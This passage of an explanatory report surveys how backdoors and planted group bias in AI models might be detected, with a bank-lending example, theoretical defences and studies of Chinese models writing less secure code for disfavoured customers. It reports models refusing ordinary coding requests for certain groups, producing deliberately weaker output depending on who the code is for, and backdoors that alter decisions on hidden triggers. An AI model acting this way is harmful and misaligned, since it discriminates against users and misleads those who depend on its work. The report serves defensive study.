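All these theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their possible values. Real applications are clustered, and a random point between two of them might describe a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, for functions without structure, querying the delivered model is no more useful than collecting fresh examples, so removing a backdoor would be as hard as learning from scratch. They call their results preliminary evidence. Alam and Saalmann list as open questions what structure is necessary, how well the method could work in practice and whether anything similar exists for natural language.

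### Flagging suspicious applications as they arrive

The 2022 theorems concern an inspector who must judge a model before seeing any triggered input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender sees one input and must decide whether it is a trigger.

The task can be defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks an honest classifier from a known class, and a trigger is then drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. Next, the attacker picks a backdoored classifier from the same class that gives a different answer from the honest one on the trigger but disagrees with it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with its trigger, and must say which pair it received.

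The defender's best strategy is to predict what the classifier's answer should be. The defender takes a small random sample of the classifier's own answers, learns from them and predicts the answer for the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote contradicts the classifier. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of being wrong is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with five input features, the VC dimension is 6, so the defender would rarely miss a backdoor that affects one input in 10,000. For large neural networks it can be many millions, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the backdoor is correspondingly rarer.

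With realistic computing power, the defence works for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size with evenly spread inputs, it takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under assumptions about obfuscation, that no efficient defence exists for general circuits, and a neural network can imitate any circuit.

The guarantee also depends on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the backdoored classifier might be indistinguishable from an honest one, and then no defence would work. A trainer who builds a rule around a particular surname or branch code has chosen the trigger, so the guarantee does not cover the most obvious way of planting bias against a group.

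In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove that for classification, a defender can flag bad inputs if and only if they can answer them correctly. One direction holds because a defender who can work out the right answer can flag any input where the model's answer differs. For tasks that generate text or images, many answers may be acceptable, so a difference is only weak evidence of a bad input. They describe one such task for which, under strong cryptographic assumptions, a defender can produce good answers but cannot detect the bad inputs.

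In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the October 2026 revision of their 2025 paper, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that a defence which does extra computation after seeing an input can be stronger than any fixed model. This supports the general idea of defending each decision as it arises. However, both versions assume that the trainer is the defender and that the attacker controls only the inputs, so neither offers the bank a guarantee against its own trainer.

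### Several independent trainers

The bank could instead buy classifiers from two trainers who do not cooperate, and send an application to a human whenever the classifiers disagree. A trigger planted by one trainer should have no effect on the other's model. This also works against natural triggers, such as a surname or a branch code, and the bank doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor, including how large a change it makes.

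Suppose two honestly trained classifiers would disagree about 5% of applications, and people review every disagreement. If someone alters a quarter of the target group's files so that one classifier refuses them, the other will still approve about 60% of those files. The disagreement rate then rises to about 19% for the target group and stays at 5% for everyone else. Reviewers can correct the wrongful refusals, and the difference between the groups gives the bank a reason to compare the files with the original forms.

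The bank can avoid most of the human review by using three classifiers and taking a majority vote. A single malicious classifier can then change the decision only when the two honest ones disagree, which limits its influence to about 5% of applications. The bank has to pay for three models instead of one.

The weak point is the assumption that separately trained classifiers fail independently. Two trainers who start from the same published model may both inherit its backdoor, and two who use the same biased records will tend to produce classifiers that make the same unfair decisions. Honestly trained classifiers may also disagree more often about small groups because they have less data on them, so applicants from those groups could wait longer for an answer.

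The bank can also split the work earlier, at the training stage. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes running outsourced training more than once to detect tampering. For models that generate text or images, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several models into a system that either produces an output or abstains. Its risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the set, even if nobody knows which those are. Picking a model at random each time would not achieve this, because one unsafe model could do harm whenever it was picked. The method requires the safe models to overlap in what they are likely to produce, and it abstains more often when they do not.

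### Simple models trained in-house

A bank whose application form has five fields may not need an outside trainer, because it could fit a logistic regression on an ordinary laptop. This model multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. It has too few weights to contain a signature check, and anyone at the bank can read what it does.

If the bank still wants to outsource the work, it can easily verify a model of this kind. With a standard penalty on large weights, logistic regression has exactly one best solution for a given set of data, and that solution does not depend on random numbers. The bank can confirm that it received this solution without a cryptographic proof, by going through the data once to check that no small change to the weights would improve the fit. If the trainer's model also had to remain secret, the bank could still ask for a proof of how it was trained.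 *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the data.

Simple models may be less accurate, particularly on long transaction histories or scanned documents. Like any model, they also learn the prejudices in past lending decisions. A dishonest employee could tamper with the records or give a postcode too much weight. But the weight applies to every application with that postcode, so an ordinary test-set audit with enough cases would detect the resulting gap.

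## Whether planted group bias has been found in deployed models

The closest thing to a real case of planted group bias involves Chinese language models that appear to write less secure software for some customers than for others. Nobody has shown that a developer intended this, and attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. Researchers have planted backdoors that make a model treat groups differently, but only in models they trained or modified for the purpose.

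### The DeepSeek code study

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of the model's programming. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for. It used 121 versions of the phrase and collected five answers to each prompt, for a total of 30,250 answers. A second language model rated the security of each answer, and was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a human reviewer's ratings of 85 answers.

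Without any such phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the phrase mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but did not give those rates.

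The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the phrase produced 250 answers, so if the baseline also rests on 250, the difference of 8.2 points is a little over two standard errors. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would produce one or two increases that large. The increases involved groups the Chinese government disfavours, which is stronger evidence because random variation would be no more likely to affect those groups than others.

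The evidence from refusals is clearer. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned a full answer in its visible reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the refusals.

CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training for this purpose had taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. Those associations might then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere.

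Other experiments show that such a side effect can depend on context. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models behaved well in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when their instructions mentioned coding, although the researchers had not deliberately trained them to respond to a trigger.

This case differs from the bank's because the phrase describes a customer and the resulting harm falls on whoever uses the software. The behaviour is also not undetectable in the cryptographic sense, since anyone can type the word "Tibet". An ordinary programming benchmark would miss the behaviour only because its tasks do not mention such customers.

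### Attempts to reproduce the effect

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, describes four attempts to find the effect, none of which showed a noticeable difference. The first compared two of CrowdStrike's phrases with a control, using 100 answers for each. The others used simpler yes-or-no questions about security, tests of general programming ability, and 282 problems for which software scanned the model's code for known flaws.

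These attempts were too small to settle the matter. If the true rates were those CrowdStrike reported, a test with 100 answers per phrase would detect the Tibet effect less than 30% of the time, and one with 282 would detect it a little under two-thirds of the time. In one of the tests, 85% of the code was vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method, and that the people repeating the work had no background in security.

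In May 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and one American one (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). When the instructions said the code was for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed smaller increases, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code when told it was for the government.

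Booz Allen recommends banning the models from government work but acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Its *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that, because of refusals, only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score. If the models refused some kinds of request more than others, the scored answers for different customers may not be comparable.

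The strictest test comes from Hirundo, which sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from models. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports that Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service many times for different customers, then attacked each service. Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the underlying rates as 70% and 59%. With 190 services for each customer, this 11-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors.

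Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, and the gap disappeared. Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, which was already fairly clear because Hirundo had run the model itself and changed only the customer. The more interesting result is that the gap seems to depend on the political training, which fits CrowdStrike's explanation. But the same change might also have removed a rule that somebody had planted to recognise these customers, and the samples were small enough that a remaining gap of several points could have gone unnoticed.

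### Hiring bias that appeared only in realistic tests

Accidental bias can also stay hidden until a particular context brings it out. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models which job applicants to interview. They used real résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or a white applicant, or a man or a woman. In simple tests with an instruction not to discriminate, the gap in interview rates was close to zero.

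The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, a racial gap of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, an openly available model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

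Small changes to the instructions had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's language about diversity, which Karvonen and Marks suspected was responsible, left the gap about as large. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For Claude 4 Sonnet, this was true even for the 63 résumés where changing the apparent race or gender reversed the decision.

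This bias is much more likely to be an accident than a group-conditional backdoor, though an auditor could easily mistake it for one. The same bias appeared in models from four competing companies, and it is hard to see why all of them would have planted it. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders and left out most of a real hiring process, including detailed job descriptions. But it shows that an employer should test a model with the same instructions it will use in hiring. An audit of decision records would include that context automatically.

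The researchers also reduced the bias without knowing its cause. They found the directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and moved the activity for each applicant to a neutral midpoint along those directions. This brought every gap below 2.5 points. Most of the models lost little general ability, although one lost 3.7 points on a standard test of knowledge. The method might weaken a planted rule that relied on the same internal signals, but the researchers did not test it on one.

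### Telling design from accident

Training records would be the most direct evidence. If they showed that the trainer had added examples linking a group to bad outcomes, that would be hard to explain innocently. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, so Chinese regulators may know more than outsiders. But a dishonest trainer could falsify its records unless the buyer had arranged for proofs of training beforehand.

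A trigger can be strong evidence of deliberate planting if it is too specific to have come from the data, like a valid digital signature or the code of a bank branch that had not yet opened. "Tibet" and "Uyghur" appear in much political writing, so a model could have learned hostile associations from it without anyone intending it. The small effect also suggests an accident, although a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect. Laboratory backdoors usually work on most triggered inputs, whereas mentioning Tibet changed the rate of vulnerable code by only eight percentage points.

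Finding even an unmistakable trigger doesn't show who planted it. Anyone who can change the weights can add a signature check with their own key, so a bank could tamper with a model after delivery and then accuse the trainer. The trainer can protect itself by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights when it delivers them. If the weights no longer match the fingerprint, someone has changed them since delivery.

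Comparison with related models can show where a behaviour came from. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often even stronger than R1's. So the behaviour can probably pass from one model to another through ordinary training data, without anyone tampering with the second model. Kimi K2.5 also refused politically sensitive requests in Booz Allen's test, but did not write worse code for the US government. So political training does not always make a model's code less secure, though this doesn't show why other models' code did get worse.

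The results of such comparisons depend on which related models are chosen. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the other models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference, so an investigator who tested only that version would have missed it. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers warn that a comparison with Chinese models might have given a different result.

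Motive is limited evidence that the flaws were planted. The Chinese government's hostility to certain groups could explain why somebody would sabotage those groups' software, but it also explains the political training that could have caused the flaws by accident. Some accusers also have commercial interests. Hirundo sells a remedy, and Booz Allen promotes its own services for testing AI models.

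### Why a clean test does not clear the trainer

If a backdoor is undetectable, a trainer who planted nothing has the same difficulty as its accuser. The effect of any test on a suspicion can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{planted}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{planted})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{honest})}$$

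The first fraction on the right is the odds of tampering before the test. The second is the probability of the test result if the model is backdoored, divided by its probability if the model is honest. By definition, an undetectable backdoor makes these probabilities almost equal for every feasible test, so the second fraction is close to 1 for any result that an honest model has a reasonable chance of producing. If the bank thought there was a 1% chance that its trainer had planted a backdoor, it should still think so after the model passes.

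A test that can detect cruder backdoors provides evidence whether or not it flags a model. If the initial probability of a backdoor were 1%, a flag from the language model that Bulut used to review changes in weights would raise it to about 28%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 0.15%. A trainer accused of planting a crude backdoor can therefore reduce suspicion by passing such a test. To answer an accusation of planting an undetectable one, the trainer needs evidence from outside the finished model, such as a proof of how it carried out the training.

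Altered files or a leaked key could still prove the accuser right, and the bank can correct unequal approval rates without first proving intent.

### Reliance on models trained elsewhere

Many companies now build on models whose training they did not see. According to figures Luria cites, Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy.

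On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on reliance on Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on in other products without disclosing its origin. According to the report's figures in Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least \$5,000 to run.

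Even a customer who asks may not learn a model's origin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned that the programming tool Cursor had built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI only after an independent developer identified it. This also makes bans harder to follow. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that in October the US government told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything developed using them. An agency can comply fully only if its suppliers know and disclose what their products contain.

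*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs recommend a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In August, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) had quoted Chinese industry experts who called the chairs' inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so it is not a neutral source.

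A better objection is that the evidence of harmful behaviour is weaker than the evidence of dependence. The chairs say that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss, and Bot Mutiny reports that they cite research on insecure code, but that research has not established intent. The uses the chairs describe are mostly customer service and programming, not decisions about loans or jobs.

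Buying an American model does not solve the problem of unseen training either. Customers of the leading commercial models usually receive neither the weights nor the training data, so they can inspect even less than someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike and Hirundo could test the models without the developers' filters because the weights were public.

A company that finds bias in an outside model might not be able to stop using it at once. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.
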